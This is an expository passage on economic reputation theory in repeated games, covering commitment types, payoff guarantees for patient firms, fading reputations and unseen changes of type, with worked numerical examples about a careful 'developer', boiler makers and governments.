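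Reputation can also matter when the audience has less doubt than in the worked example. Milgrom and Roberts describe a case with two possible entrants in which the chain and the first entrant both know that the chain is not a predator, and each knows that the other knows. The first entrant still stays out because the chain, unsure what the second entrant knows, would fight the first in the hope of keeping the second uncertain. Fighting costs the chain 0.2 and gives it an even chance of saving 1 later, so its expected net gain is 0.3. Similarly, a boiler maker might protect its record even if every customer were privately sure that it cared only about profit, because it could not tell whether they were all sure.

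A taste for care can produce a developer that always takes care, but no set of one-round payoffs directly produces tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its opponent's last move. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that even such rules can come from ordinary motives. They take any finitely repeated game with commitment types and replace each of those types with a "twin", which can choose any action and maximises the sum of its one-round payoffs.

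The twin is unsure what those payoffs are. It thinks its opponent may be one of several strange types that will reward certain moves, and whose own moves will show the twin which action is best for it in the last round. Even if these types are very improbable, they determine what the twin does, because it believes its choices do not affect its payoff against an ordinary opponent. Weinstein and Yildiz choose these beliefs so that the twin's only sensible plan is the rule the commitment type would follow. The normal players then face the same uncertainty about conduct as before and have the same equilibria. A researcher who saw only the players' actions would find it almost impossible to tell which model was correct.

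The result holds only if the payoffs might be very different from the ones in the table. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that if everyone knows the payoffs are close to those of a game like product choice, the one-round equilibrium is again the only outcome in every period, however many periods there are. Doubt about whether care costs the developer 1 or 1.1 would not change the outcome, because the developer would be careless in the last period either way. Their construction also relies on players that do not know their own payoffs. This is a strange assumption for a boiler maker, which presumably knows roughly what its boilers cost.

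These replies show that commitment types are possible, but they leave open which rules an audience should consider and how likely it should consider each one. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their version of the theory is just as sensitive to this choice as the original. The objection seems weak against the always-careful type, since firms with strict values or rigid procedures surely exist. It is much stronger against an elaborate rule that a modeller picks to explain one pattern of behaviour. Only evidence about real firms can supply the 2% in the worked example. The figure matters less when the developer is patient and the game has no end, provided the audience thinks an always-careful type is possible.

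### The two approaches compared

| | Equilibrium reputation | Type-based reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the link** | Strategies that make reliance depend on the record | Bayes' rule, applied to doubt about the developer's type |
| **Number of equilibria** | Many, including permanent carelessness | One in the worked example; often several when the game has no end |
| **Meaning of a lapse** | A breach that reveals nothing about the developer's motives | Proof, under perfect monitoring, that the developer is not the commitment type |
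| **Effect of a known end** | No care in any period of the product-choice game | Care until the last few periods, if the game is long enough |

Whether the audience can forgive a lapse depends on what the lapse means. With an equilibrium reputation, a fresh start can tempt both sides. That option is not available with a type-based reputation, because the audience has learned something from the lapse that no agreement can make it forget. Kreps and Wilson observe that reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is, and in the worked example the normal type protects its record so carefully because a single lapse would destroy it.

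However, a lapse need not end all reliance. Once the audience knows that the developer is normal, the two are playing the game with known motives. The developer then has no further reason to take care if the game has a known end. Without a known end, all the equilibria of the previous section are possible again, and customers who no longer believe that the developer is committed to safety could still rely on it fully because it has future sales to lose.

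## What a patient developer can secure by acting like a safe type

In the worked example, working backwards from a known last period settled what both sides did at every step. Without a known last period, this method has no starting point, and the game often has several equilibria. Fudenberg and Levine avoided having to work them out by asking what a normal developer would earn if it took care in every period, as the always-careful type does. The developer can always choose to do this, so in any equilibrium it must earn at least that much.

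Their 1989 theorem requires only that the audience give some positive probability, however small, to a type that always plays the Stackelberg strategy. A normal developer's payoff in any Nash equilibrium then exceeds a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1. In the product-choice game the Stackelberg payoff is 2, whereas a patient developer whose motives customers know can get anything from 1 to 2.

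### Counting the periods of doubt

Suppose the audience initially assigns a 1% probability to the developer being the always-careful type, monitoring is perfect, and the developer takes care in every period. A period is doubtful if, before it begins, the audience considers care no more likely than carelessness. In all other periods, the audience relies fully on the developer.

When the audience sees care, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the always-careful type by the probability the audience had given to care. In a doubtful period the divisor is at most 1/2, so the probability of the always-careful type at least doubles. In other periods it never falls. Six doublings take it from 1% to 64%, and a seventh would take it past 100%, so there can be at most six doubtful periods, however long the game lasts. In Manea's general version, the limit is the logarithm of the initial probability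 divided by the logarithm of the threshold (1/2 here).

A careful developer earns at least 0 in a doubtful period and 2 in any other. Early losses lower the discounted average most, so the worst case is six doubtful periods at the start, which gives an average of 2δ⁶. That is about 1.47 at δ = 0.95 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. Below a δ of about 0.89, the bound is less than 1, which the developer could secure anyway by never taking care.

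The periods in which customers doubt the developer can come later in the game. In the ten-year cycle described earlier, customers correctly expected carelessness in year eleven. If there is also a 1% chance that the developer is the always-careful type, taking care in year eleven convinces customers at once that it is. At δ = 0.95, a developer that does this earns 0 that year and can earn 2 in every later year, for a discounted average of 1.9. It would average about 1.37 if it began the careless decade on schedule, so the cycle is no longer an equilibrium.

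The only belief the proof uses is the probability that customers give to the always-careful type. Mailath and Samuelson emphasise that other types don't matter, even if customers take some "quite crazy types" seriously. This partly answers the complaint that a modeller can get any result by choosing the right commitment type. Customers might think it far more likely that the developer is committed to care in alternate years, and a patient developer could still secure nearly 2, provided customers don't rule out the always-careful type. Wolitzky adds that the players need not be in equilibrium. Customers can have a mistaken theory of what normal developers do, as long as they act sensibly on it and the developer anticipates how they will act.

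As in the game with a known end, the initial probability can be very small. If it is one in a million, there are at most 19 doubtful periods, and the bound is still 1.96 at δ = 0.999.

But the developer has to be around long enough to benefit. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) identifies one assumption as crucial, that the long-lived player will very probably play a great many periods. The developer from an earlier section, with a δ of 0.95 and a one in ten chance of closing each period, behaves as though its δ were 0.855, so its bound is only 0.78. The audience must also be able to see whether the developer takes care in periods when the audience holds back, which may not be possible for customers who don't buy at all.

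### When the audience sees only results

The doubling argument fails when results are noisy, because a careful developer sometimes has a bad result, which lowers the probability that it is the always-careful type. Fudenberg and Levine extended the theorem to this case in 1992, using advanced probability theory. Gossner's *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (2011) introduced a much shorter method, which Mailath and Samuelson set out in full.

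The method measures how wrong the audience's forecasts are. Let p(x) be the true probability of a result x and q(x) the probability that the audience gives it. The relative entropy of the forecast is

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible results and the logarithm is natural. It is an average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of how far the forecast understated each result. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise.

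Suppose the developer always takes care and the audience thinks care and carelessness equally likely. Under perfect monitoring, the audience assigns probability 1/2 to seeing care, which is certain, so the relative entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose instead that the audience sees only results, which are good two thirds of the time after care and one third of the time after carelessness. It then expects a good result with probability 1/2, while the true probability is 2/3, and the relative entropy is about 0.06. These are critical values, because the audience relies fully on the developer whenever the relative entropy is smaller.

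The audience's forecast of a whole record, such as the results of the next fifty years, is an average over the types the developer might be, with 1% of the weight on the always-careful type. If an always-careful developer would produce a particular record with probability P, the audience gives that record a probability of at least P/100. The true probability is therefore never more than 100 times the forecast. The relative entropy is an average of the logarithms of such ratios, so it is at most log 100, or about 4.61. If the always-careful type has initial probability μ, the bound is −log μ for records of any length.

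The error in forecasting the whole record equals the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each period from the ones before it. This property, called the chain rule, holds because the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its successive results, and logarithms turn products into sums. Over the entire future, the expected errors total at most 4.61.

Each doubtful period contributes at least the critical value. With perfect monitoring, 4.61 divided by 0.69 is 6.6, so there are again at most six doubtful periods. With the noisy results, 4.61 divided by the unrounded critical value of 0.0566 is about 81. This limit applies to the average number of doubtful periods, because a careful developer's results depend partly on luck.

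The table shows the lowest payoff a normal developer can receive if the doubtful periods all come first. Figures below 1 don't help the developer.

| What the audience sees | Initial probability of always-careful type | Most doubtful periods | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1% | 6 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Actions | One in a million | 19 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
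| Results, good 90% of the time after care and 20% after carelessness | 1% | About 16 | 0.89 | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| Results, good 67% of the time after care and 33% after carelessness | 1% | About 81 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 1.84 |

Eighty-one years is too long for any boiler maker to wait. If customers learned as much each week as the example assumes they learn each period, the wait would be about a year and a half. A developer that discounts the future at 5% a year has a δ of about 0.999 per week, so it could then secure 1.84. But a week's results would probably reveal less than a year's.

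Noise lowers the bound, but it lowers the most the developer could earn with known motives even more, to 1 when results are good 67% and 33% of the time. Mailath and Samuelson point out that, relative to that maximum, uncertainty about the developer's type is worth more under noise than under perfect monitoring.

All of this assumes that customers know how often an always-careful developer would have good results. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers the product-choice game when customers are certain that this rate is slightly higher than it really is, perhaps because they imagine that such a developer has exceptional quality control. They judge the normal type correctly. A developer that takes care in every period then has slightly too few good results to look like the always-careful type, so customers find it easier to believe that they are dealing with a normal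 developer. Vong proves that an extremely patient developer then earns no more than it could if its motives were known, however small the customers' mistake. The gain from reputation survives if customers consider at least one committed type that would produce the results they see, even if they are wrong about how it does so.

The order of the limits matters. Vong fixes the size of the mistake, lets δ approach 1, and only then shrinks the mistake. A developer with a given δ is in less danger, and small mistakes seem fairly harmless at ordinary levels of patience. If customers overestimate the always-careful type's rate of good results by one percentage point, the poor fit adds only about 0.0002 to the forecasting error each period. At δ = 0.999, this lowers the 1.84 in the table by less than 0.01. Large mistakes can still remove the guarantee altogether. If customers overestimate the rate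 by ten points, the same method no longer secures even 1.

### What the public gets

The theorem gives a lower bound on the developer's payoff. It does not show that the developer will take care, because other strategies may also secure a payoff of nearly 2. Wolitzky makes this point when explaining the intuition for the theorem.

Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, worked out how often a patient developer can take care in equilibrium when monitoring is perfect and the developer might be an always-careful type. In some equilibria it always takes care, for example because customers would stop relying on it after a lapse. Two requirements determine the lowest frequency. Customers must be willing to choose as they do, and the developer must earn about 2, since it could get that by imitating the always-careful type. With the payoffs in the product-choice table, the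 frequency can be anywhere from one third to 1.

After a lapse has revealed that the developer is normal, play in an equilibrium near the lower end can settle into a simple pattern. When customers rely on it fully, the developer takes care half the time, at random. It earns 2 if it takes care and 3 if it doesn't, but each lapse is followed by one period (occasionally two) in which customers rely on it only partly, it is careless again, and it earns 1. The gain of 1 from the lapse and the later loss of 1 nearly cancel when δ is close to 1. Customers rely fully in about two thirds of periods and get care in half of those. The developer averages 2, the same as if it had always taken care, while customers average about 1.33 instead of 3.

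A patient developer with a valuable reputation could therefore be careless two thirds of the time. Li and Pei's formula also shows how a policymaker could raise the minimum. If γ is the probability of care above which customers rely fully, and c is the cost of care as a share of what full reliance is worth to the developer, the lowest frequency is

γ(1 − c)/(1 − γc).

Both γ and c are 1/2 in the product-choice game. A subsidy of 0.6 for limited reliance, such as help with the cost of alarms and inspections, would raise γ to 0.8 and the lowest frequency of care to two thirds. The subsidy makes customers harder to satisfy, so the developer has to take care more often to win the full reliance it still needs to earn 2. These frequencies are averages over all the ways an equilibrium could play out, so one developer's record can't confirm or refute them.

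The gap between the developer's interest and the public's widens if customers consider less careful commitment types. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a type that takes care two thirds of the time, at random. Customers who were sure they faced this type would still rely fully and get an average of 2 instead of 3, and the developer would earn 2.33. If customers give this type any positive probability, a sufficiently patient normal developer can secure nearly 2.33. However, it would need much more patience, because the type's conduct is close to the point at which customers stop relying fully. The critical value is therefore about 0.06 even under perfect monitoring, and with a 1% initial probability there could be 81 doubtful periods instead of six.

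### If every type is tempted

Some people doubt that any firm is always careful, arguing that even the most conscientious boiler maker saves money by skipping an inspection. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studies sellers for whom high effort always costs something. The cost varies from seller to seller, and only the seller knows its own. In Pei's main model, buyers move first, but the results also apply when both sides move at once.

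Pei finds the highest payoff that each type of patient seller can get in any equilibrium. Measure payoffs so that limited reliance on a careless developer is worth 0 and full reliance on a careless developer is worth 1. Let θ be the developer's own cost of care on this scale, θ₁ the lowest cost that customers think possible, and γ the probability of care they require. The highest payoff is

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁).

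The first factor is the Stackelberg payoff when the developer can commit to randomising. The second is a multiplier below 1, which depends on the lowest possible cost but not on how likely customers think that cost is.

In the units of the product-choice table, care costs the developer 1. If customers knew this, the developer could earn at most 2. If they think its cost might be as low as 0.4, it can earn up to about 2.33, and if they think it might be as low as 0.1, up to about 2.46. As the lowest cost customers consider possible approaches zero, this maximum approaches the 2.5 available from a binding commitment. A developer that has the lowest cost gains nothing from customers' uncertainty, because it has no better type to imitate.

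These are the highest payoffs a developer can get, but they are not guaranteed. If taking care lowers every type's payoff, permanent carelessness is again an equilibrium of the product-choice game. Customers expect every type to be careless and rely only partly, and no type gains by taking care because doing so won't change their expectations. Pei acknowledges this as a disadvantage of leaving out commitment types. The guarantee in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem therefore depends on the possibility of a developer that would take care even if customers never rewarded it, not just one that loses little by taking care.

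A good developer's record also looks different in Pei's model. In the equilibria that are best for the developer, every type is sometimes careful and sometimes careless. Customers would eventually stop relying on a developer that was always careless. If the lowest-cost type were always careful, a single lapse would prove that the developer was a different type, and the type with the next-lowest cost could no longer benefit from being mistaken for the lowest-cost type.

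In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the lowest-cost type sometimes lapses while customers are still learning, so other types can also lapse and then rebuild their reputations. If the required probability of care is one half, types with intermediate costs take care in about half of the periods in which customers rely on them, and the lowest-cost type does so at least that often. An occasional lapse therefore doesn't rule out the lowest-cost type, whereas under perfect monitoring it would immediately rule out a commitment type. Pei's predictions hold for each sequence of choices that is optimal for the developer, so a researcher could test them on a single firm's record.

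### If the developer knows something about the product

In the models so far, customers care only about what the developer does. In Wolitzky's restaurant example, diners want a cook who is both talented and hard-working. They can become sure the cook will keep working hard and still not want to eat there.

Pei (2018), in *Reputation Effects under Interdependent Values*, analyses this problem with a firm that wants to keep competitors out. Only the firm knows the state of demand in its market. In one state, a competitor that enters loses money if it meets a price war, while in the other it makes money anyway. If the firm starts a price war against every entrant, competitors come to expect one. But if they believe that firms are more likely to fight in the state where entrants profit despite a price war, each price war also makes entry look more attractive. The firm can then fight every entrant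 and still face new competitors every year.

Something similar could happen to a boiler maker that knows whether its design has a hidden flaw. Suppose customers initially see a 1% chance that the maker is always careful and has a sound design, and a 5% chance that it is a normal maker with a flawed one. Suppose also that only these two types would keep up strict inspections for ten years, the second because it fears the flaw will be discovered. After ten years of strict inspections, customers would think a flaw five times as likely as a sound design. They would be certain the inspections would continue, but they would still rely on the maker only partly.

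A tiny probability of a commitment type is therefore no longer enough to secure the guarantee. Pei shows that, without restrictions on the developer's payoffs, the guarantee holds only when the types with bad news are not too likely relative to the commitment type. When commitment types are rare, a developer may gain so little from its reputation that it strictly prefers to abandon that reputation.

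The guarantee returns if good products and careful conduct go together. Pei assumes that customers have only two choices, that care is relatively easier for a developer with a better product, and that customers value care more when the product is better. One of Pei's examples is custom software, where talented engineers both write a better program and find it easier to deliver on time. A record of care then suggests a good product as well as careful conduct in the future. If customers are initially optimistic about the product, a patient developer can again secure the payoff from committing to care, however unlikely the commitment types are.

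If customers start out pessimistic and commitment types are rare, the developer secures less, but its conduct becomes predictable. In every equilibrium, developers with products above a certain quality always take care, and those below it never do. A developer exactly at the cutoff chooses at random between the two and keeps to its choice. After a lapse, customers think worse of the product itself, so the developer can no longer earn what it did before. This rules out the pattern in which the developer was careless two thirds of the time, which depended on customers returning after each lapse. Pei presents this result as a foundation for Klein and Leffler's assumption that customers leave a firm that cheats them. The result applies when firms know more about their quality than customers do and customers doubt that quality.

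## Why reputations fade and how changes of type renew them

The guarantee of nearly 2 for a patient developer is calculated as of the first day. Cripps and colleagues studied what customers believe much later, and proved that a normal developer cannot permanently keep a reputation for being committed to care if customers see only noisy results.

In their main theorem, the developer is either normal or a commitment type that acts the same way in every period. Every result must be possible whatever the developer does, so no single result can reveal the developer's type. Customers must be able to tell care from carelessness by how often good results occur over a long time. They must also have exactly one best response to the commitment type's conduct, and a normal developer facing that response must prefer to act differently from the commitment type. The product-choice game meets these conditions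 if the commitment type is always careful and results are good two thirds of the time after care and one third of the time after carelessness.

The theorem then implies that in every Nash equilibrium, if the developer is normal, the probability that customers assign to the commitment type converges to zero with probability one.

The result depends on noise, because when customers see actions directly, both types can take care in every period forever. A normal developer knows that one lapse would expose it. The theorem still applies with visible actions if the commitment type takes care at random three quarters of the time, since a single action is only weak evidence about that rule. The result also requires customers to have a single best response to the commitment type's behavior. A normal developer could permanently keep a reputation for taking care exactly half the time, because customers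 are then indifferent and, in some equilibria with known motives, a normal developer takes care half the time anyway.

### Why the belief cannot settle above zero

The reason is easiest to see if everyone's behaviour depends only on the customers' current belief about the type. Suppose that at some belief the normal developer takes care for certain. Both types then behave alike, so customers learn nothing about the type from the result and their belief doesn't change. The next period will be the same after a bad result as after a good one, so care costs 1 and earns nothing. A normal developer must therefore be careless with some probability in every period, and over time customers learn its type from its results.

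The full proof drops that simplification and works by contradiction. Customers' belief next period, averaged over the possible results, equals their belief now. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and one that stays between 0 and 1 eventually settles down. Suppose the belief settles above zero even though the developer is normal. If customers expected the two types to produce good results at different rates, they would still be learning, so by this point they must expect care from both. They therefore rely fully on the developer, even after bad results.

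The developer knows its own past conduct and everything its customers know, so it can work out that they have stopped reacting to its results. At δ = 0.95, a saving of 1 today outweighs any loss that begins 80 or more periods later. Once the developer is confident that customers will ignore its results for at least 80 periods, it is careless. Customers can follow this reasoning too, so they cannot go on expecting care, which contradicts the assumption.

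The theorem does not give a rate for the fading, which can be very slow. Suppose a normal developer lapses at random in one period in ten, and customers know that a normal developer would do this. With the same noisy results, the odds that the developer is the commitment type take about 1,900 periods to fall by a factor of 100. If it lapses half the time, the same fall takes about 78 periods. A normal developer that rarely lapses could easily go out of business before anyone was sure of its type.

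As the belief fades, behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the game with known motives. With results this noisy, the only equilibrium outcome of that game is a careless developer and limited reliance by customers. If results are instead good 90% of the time after care and 20% after carelessness, customers may still rely on the developer quite often, because an equilibrium reputation can replace the type-based one. Cripps and colleagues also show, under a technical assumption, that there is always an equilibrium in which the developer very probably ends up permanently careless.

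Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson extend the theorem to several commitment types and, under further conditions, to a long-lived audience such as a regulator. Their follow-up, *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), shows that reputations are also temporary when the developer cannot see what customers observe.

### Meeting a developer midway through its life

The fading of reputations is consistent with the payoff guarantee because the two results hold different things fixed. For a given belief, the guarantee applies if the developer is patient enough. In the theorem on fading reputations, the developer's patience is fixed while time passes, and the belief eventually falls too low for the developer to benefit.

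With δ = 0.995 and the noisier results, the method of the previous section guarantees a normal developer at least 1.63 if customers give the always-careful type a probability of 10%. The guarantee falls to 1.33 at 1% and 1.09 at 0.1%. Below about 1 in 2,500, it is less than the 1 that the developer can get by never taking care. For a more patient developer, the guarantee stays above 1 at lower beliefs, but for any δ below 1 the belief eventually falls too low. Mailath and Samuelson note that a lucky run of results can lift the belief and raise the guarantee above 1 again, though this becomes less likely as the record lengthens.

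Late periods hardly affect the developer's average payoff as calculated on the first day. At δ = 0.995, all the periods after the first thousand together carry a weight of about 0.7%, so the average can be high even if every customer from then on gets a careless product.

Cripps and colleagues give those later customers as one reason for studying the long run. Another is that analysts often study a relationship that is already under way without knowing how old it is. An analyst who starts studying a boiler maker in its fortieth year cannot use the guarantee from year one and has to recalculate it from what customers believe now.

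The theorem is no reason to distrust old firms, because it describes only firms that are normal. In equilibrium, customers' beliefs are right on average, so 60% of the makers they consider 60% likely to be committed are committed, whatever their age. If customers who have watched the results for decades still think a maker is probably committed, the observer should take that seriously, because a normal maker would have had a long time to reveal its type. Customers' continued reliance on the maker is weaker evidence, since an equilibrium reputation can also sustain it. The observer also needs some reason to think that the people who produced the firm's record still run it.

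### Evidence about motives that does not come from conduct

Customers may also learn about a boiler maker's motives from a leaked memo or a former manager's account. Wiseman (2009), in *Reputation and exogenous private learning*, added such evidence to the chain-store game by giving competitors noisy signals of the chain's type. Hu (2013), in *Reputation in the Presence of Noisy Exogenous Learning*, extended the analysis to a much wider class of games.

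Mailath and Samuelson apply it to the product-choice game with perfect monitoring. After each period, customers receive a signal of the developer's type that is wrong with probability α, whatever the developer does, so they eventually learn the type. This might seem to destroy the guarantee, since a very patient developer earns nearly all of its discounted payoff after customers have become almost certain that it is normal.

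The guarantee survives in a weaker form. However sure customers are, an act of care in a doubtful period still at least doubles the probability of the always-careful type, before they take account of that period's signal. The signals then wear the probability down again, so there can be infinitely many doubtful periods, but they cannot come too close together. In the earlier proof, the customers' forecasting errors could never total more than −log μ, where μ is the initial probability of the always-careful type, and each doubtful period used up at least log 2. With outside signals, this limit grows every period by the relative entropy of the signals,

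ℓ = (1 − 2α) log((1 − α)/α).

In the long run, therefore, at most a share ℓ/log 2 of periods can be doubtful. A developer that always takes care earns 2 in the rest, so as δ approaches 1 it can secure

2(1 − ℓ/log 2).

If the signals are wrong 40% of the time, at most about 12% of periods are doubtful and the developer can secure 1.77. If they are wrong 30% of the time, the figures are 49% and 1.02. Mailath and Samuelson note that the formula guarantees no payoff above 0 once α is below 0.22. It already stops being useful at about 0.30, where the guaranteed payoff drops below 1, so signals that are right just over 70% of the time are enough to remove the guarantee. A normal developer might still do well in some equilibria, but it could no longer rely on imitation to protect it in all of them.

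Greater patience does not help here. Hu explains that patience makes the loss from overcoming customers' initial doubts negligible, but the outside evidence keeps arriving for as long as the game lasts. The best type to imitate may also change. If the evidence quickly distinguishes a normal developer from an always-careful one, the developer may secure a higher payoff by imitating a less careful type that is harder to rule out.

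Hu's formula improves on Wiseman's. For chain-store signals that are right 60% of the time, it deducts only a fifth as much from the Stackelberg payoff. Both formulas require that no signal be conclusive. A memo that no committed developer could have written would violate this requirement, because it would immediately prove that the developer isn't committed.

### When the type can change unseen

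In all these models the developer's type is fixed at the start, and customers gradually become less uncertain about it. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs some way to renew that uncertainty. The obvious way is to let the type change. Mailath and Samuelson observe that a diner who has a bad meal at a favourite restaurant may suspect that something there has changed, rather than decide that all the earlier good meals were flukes.

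*Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan 2001) develops a model of this kind to explain how some governments treat property. Its examples include Brazil's freezing of bank accounts and Argentina's devaluation, which both came without warning after long stable periods. The governments then had to rebuild trust slowly. Standard reputation models with permanent types do not fit this pattern because they predict good conduct nearly all the time.

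Mailath and Samuelson adapt the model to the product-choice game with perfect monitoring. Suppose a boiler maker keeps the same managers each year with probability 0.95. Otherwise new managers take over without customers noticing, and they are committed to taking care with probability 0.2. If the maker lapses, its managers that year were certainly normal. It can be committed the following year only if new, committed managers take over, which has probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

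As long as customers think the maker no more likely than not to be committed, a normal maker randomises so that the overall chance of care is exactly one half. A careful year then doubles the probability μ that the managers were committed in that year. Allowing for a possible change of managers, the probability for the next year is

0.95 × 2μ + 0.01 = 1.9μ + 0.01.

Starting from 1%, it takes five careful years in a row to pass one half.

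| Careful years since the last lapse | Probability that the maker is committed | Normal maker's chance of care | Overall chance of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 49% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 47% | 50% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 0% | 51% |
| 6 or more | 96% | 0% | 96% |

As in the game with a known end, normal makers cannot always be careless in the early years, because imitating a committed maker would then be profitable. When types can change, they cannot always take care either, because customers would go on relying on a maker that had just lapsed, and it would lose nothing by lapsing. This problem does not arise with permanent types, because a lapse marks the maker as normal forever. Phelan shows that in his model random betrayal occurs however small the chance of a change in type is.

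Customers therefore cannot predict a lapse from a maker's record. In each of the first five years they face a 50% chance of one, however long the record has been clean. A normal maker's own chance of lapsing rises from 51% to 68% over those years, but the growing probability that the maker is committed exactly offsets the rise. Mailath and Samuelson describe a normal player that has long worked on its reputation as just as likely to give it up as one that is just starting, but by their own formula that is true only of the overall chance that customers face.

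After five careful years, customers rely fully and a normal maker is certain to lapse. If the sixth year is also careful, that year's managers must have been committed. The probability that the next year's managers are committed is then 96%, and further careful years cannot raise it. The remaining 4% is the chance that normal managers have just taken over, in which case they lapse immediately.

If customers do notice a change of managers, their estimate should return to 20%, whatever the maker's record. For a maker that has just lapsed, the estimate would rise from 1%, and two careful years would then take it above 50%. A maker with a long clean record would fall from 96%.

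In the product-choice version, customers' reliance recovers much faster than their belief. At δ = 0.95, they rely fully with about 45% probability in the year after a lapse, and with certainty after one careful year, even though they are still indifferent. This happens because carelessness always saves the developer exactly 1, no matter how much customers rely on the developer.

Phelan's government, by contrast, can either tax output at a fixed rate or confiscate all of it, so it gains more from confiscating when more households produce. It resists this growing temptation only if each further period of good conduct brings more trust. Suppose the tax rate is 50%, production costs a quarter of output, the discount factor is 0.96 and the type changes as in the boiler example. Then 48% of households produce just after a confiscation, and the share rises to 74%, 87%, 94% and 98% before everyone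 produces.

These patterns rest on the assumption that conduct depends only on the current belief about the type. Phelan also describes an equilibrium without this assumption, in which households refuse to produce for a fixed number of periods after a confiscation. After that, all of them produce, and the government, if it is patient enough, behaves well permanently. Betrayal is entirely avoidable in this equilibrium, so erratic betrayal is a property of one plausible equilibrium and does not follow from changing types alone.

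### How rare a change may be

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012), in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, show that unseen changes of type can make the payoff guarantee last. They give a lower bound on a normal developer's payoff at the start of the game and another that holds after any history, however bad. Let λ be the probability that the current managers stay for another period, and let μ now be the probability that new managers are committed. Let d* be the critical relative entropy from the previous section, about 0.057 for the noisier results. In the product-choice game, the bound after any history is

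2 − (2/d*) × [−(1 − δ) log((1 − λ)μ) − log λ],

or 0 if this is negative.

The term in (1 − λ)μ reflects the lower bound on the belief that the developer is committed. Committed managers may always have just arrived, so this belief never drops below (1 − λ)μ, and a sufficiently patient developer can rebuild its reputation from there. But frequent changes also make the past record a poor guide to the present managers, and the term in log λ reflects this.

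The guarantee is highest when the managers change at an intermediate rate. With the noisier results, δ = 0.999 and μ = 0.2, the formula gives only 0.03 if they change once in 20 periods on average. The guarantee rises to 1.43 if they change once in 100 periods and 1.66 if once in 1,000, then falls to 1.46 if once in a million and 0.97 if once in a trillion. The last figure is less than the developer could get anyway.

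As both δ and λ approach 1, the guarantee approaches the full Stackelberg payoff of 2 after every history, provided that (1 − δ) log(1 − λ) approaches zero. This condition is mild, since it holds even if the chance of a change shrinks as fast as the tenth power of 1 − δ, or any other fixed power. It fails only if changes become so rare that the belief can fall too far for even a very patient developer to recover.

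In this result, reputation is permanent in the sense that the developer's payoff stays high, even if it takes little care. In the boiler example, a normal maker lapses in more than half of its years, but at δ = 0.95 its discounted average payoff for as long as its managers stay is about 1.89 just after a lapse and 2 at any other time.

### When the audience chooses the replacement

In these models, the type changes at random. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) instead let the audience change it by replacing the incumbent. Their main example is voters and politicians, though they also mention boards that dismiss chief executives. In each period, a short-lived voter looks at the incumbent's results and either keeps the incumbent or brings in a newcomer from a large pool. Some politicians always work hard, while the rest are opportunists who want to stay in office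 and dislike effort. The voter loses little or nothing by replacing an incumbent.

When effort is demanding, results are noisy or politicians are impatient, there may be no equilibrium in which opportunists always work. Kartik and colleagues prove that in exactly this case, voters in every equilibrium eventually remove every opportunist who takes office and at some point find a good politician whom they keep forever. This is certain to happen because the incentives are too weak to discipline opportunists, who sooner or later build up a record bad enough for voters to prefer a newcomer. The result requires a supply of newcomers and an easy way to switch, so it fits a board choosing managers better than a town with a single boiler maker.

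When conditions favour incentives, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists work in every period. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, no matter how long the game has lasted. In these equilibria, voters sometimes dismiss an incumbent whose record has earned a better reputation than a newcomer's. They are right to, because an opportunist in that position is more likely to shirk than one who has just arrived, by enough to outweigh the better reputation.

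## Showing that one is not the bad type

In most of the models so far, a normal developer earned reliance by behaving like a better type, but it can also gain by behaving unlike a worse one. Adding only an inept type to the product-choice game changes little. The inept type matters much more when the price depends on how good customers expect the product to be, because any doubt about the developer's competence then lowers the price it can charge.

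### Customers who fear an inept firm

In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, Mailath and Samuelson (2001) study a market with inept and competent firms. The competent firms are normal types, for which taking care costs c per period, and no firm is committed to taking care. Customers see whether each period's result was good or bad and pay what they expect the product to be worth.

Suppose a working boiler is worth £1,000 to a customer and a faulty one is worth nothing. Boilers work 90% of the time after care and 20% of the time after carelessness. If customers expect competent makers to take care, they pay £900 to a maker they are sure is competent and £200 to one they are sure is inept. If μ is the probability that the maker is competent, the price in pounds is

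P(μ) = 200 + 700μ.

A good result raises the probability of competence to some higher value μ₊, and a bad result lowers it to μ₋. Care makes a good result more likely by p − q, or 0.7 here. With λ again the chance that the managers stay for another period, care is worthwhile whenever

δλ(p − q)[P(μ₊) − P(μ₋)] ≥ c.

The left side is the expected gain in next period's price. A better reputation also raises later prices, so taking care can be profitable even when this condition fails.

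The table shows the size of this gain when δ is 0.95 and the managers never change.

| Probability that the maker is competent | Next price after a good result | Next price after a bad result | Value today of next year's gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £773 | £278 | £329 |
| 90% | £883 | £571 | £208 |
| 99% | £898 | £848 | £34 |
| 99.9% | £900 | £894 | £4 |

Once customers are nearly sure that the maker is competent, they blame a bad boiler on bad luck. If care costs £40, a maker with a reputation of 99.9% has almost no reason to pay for it.

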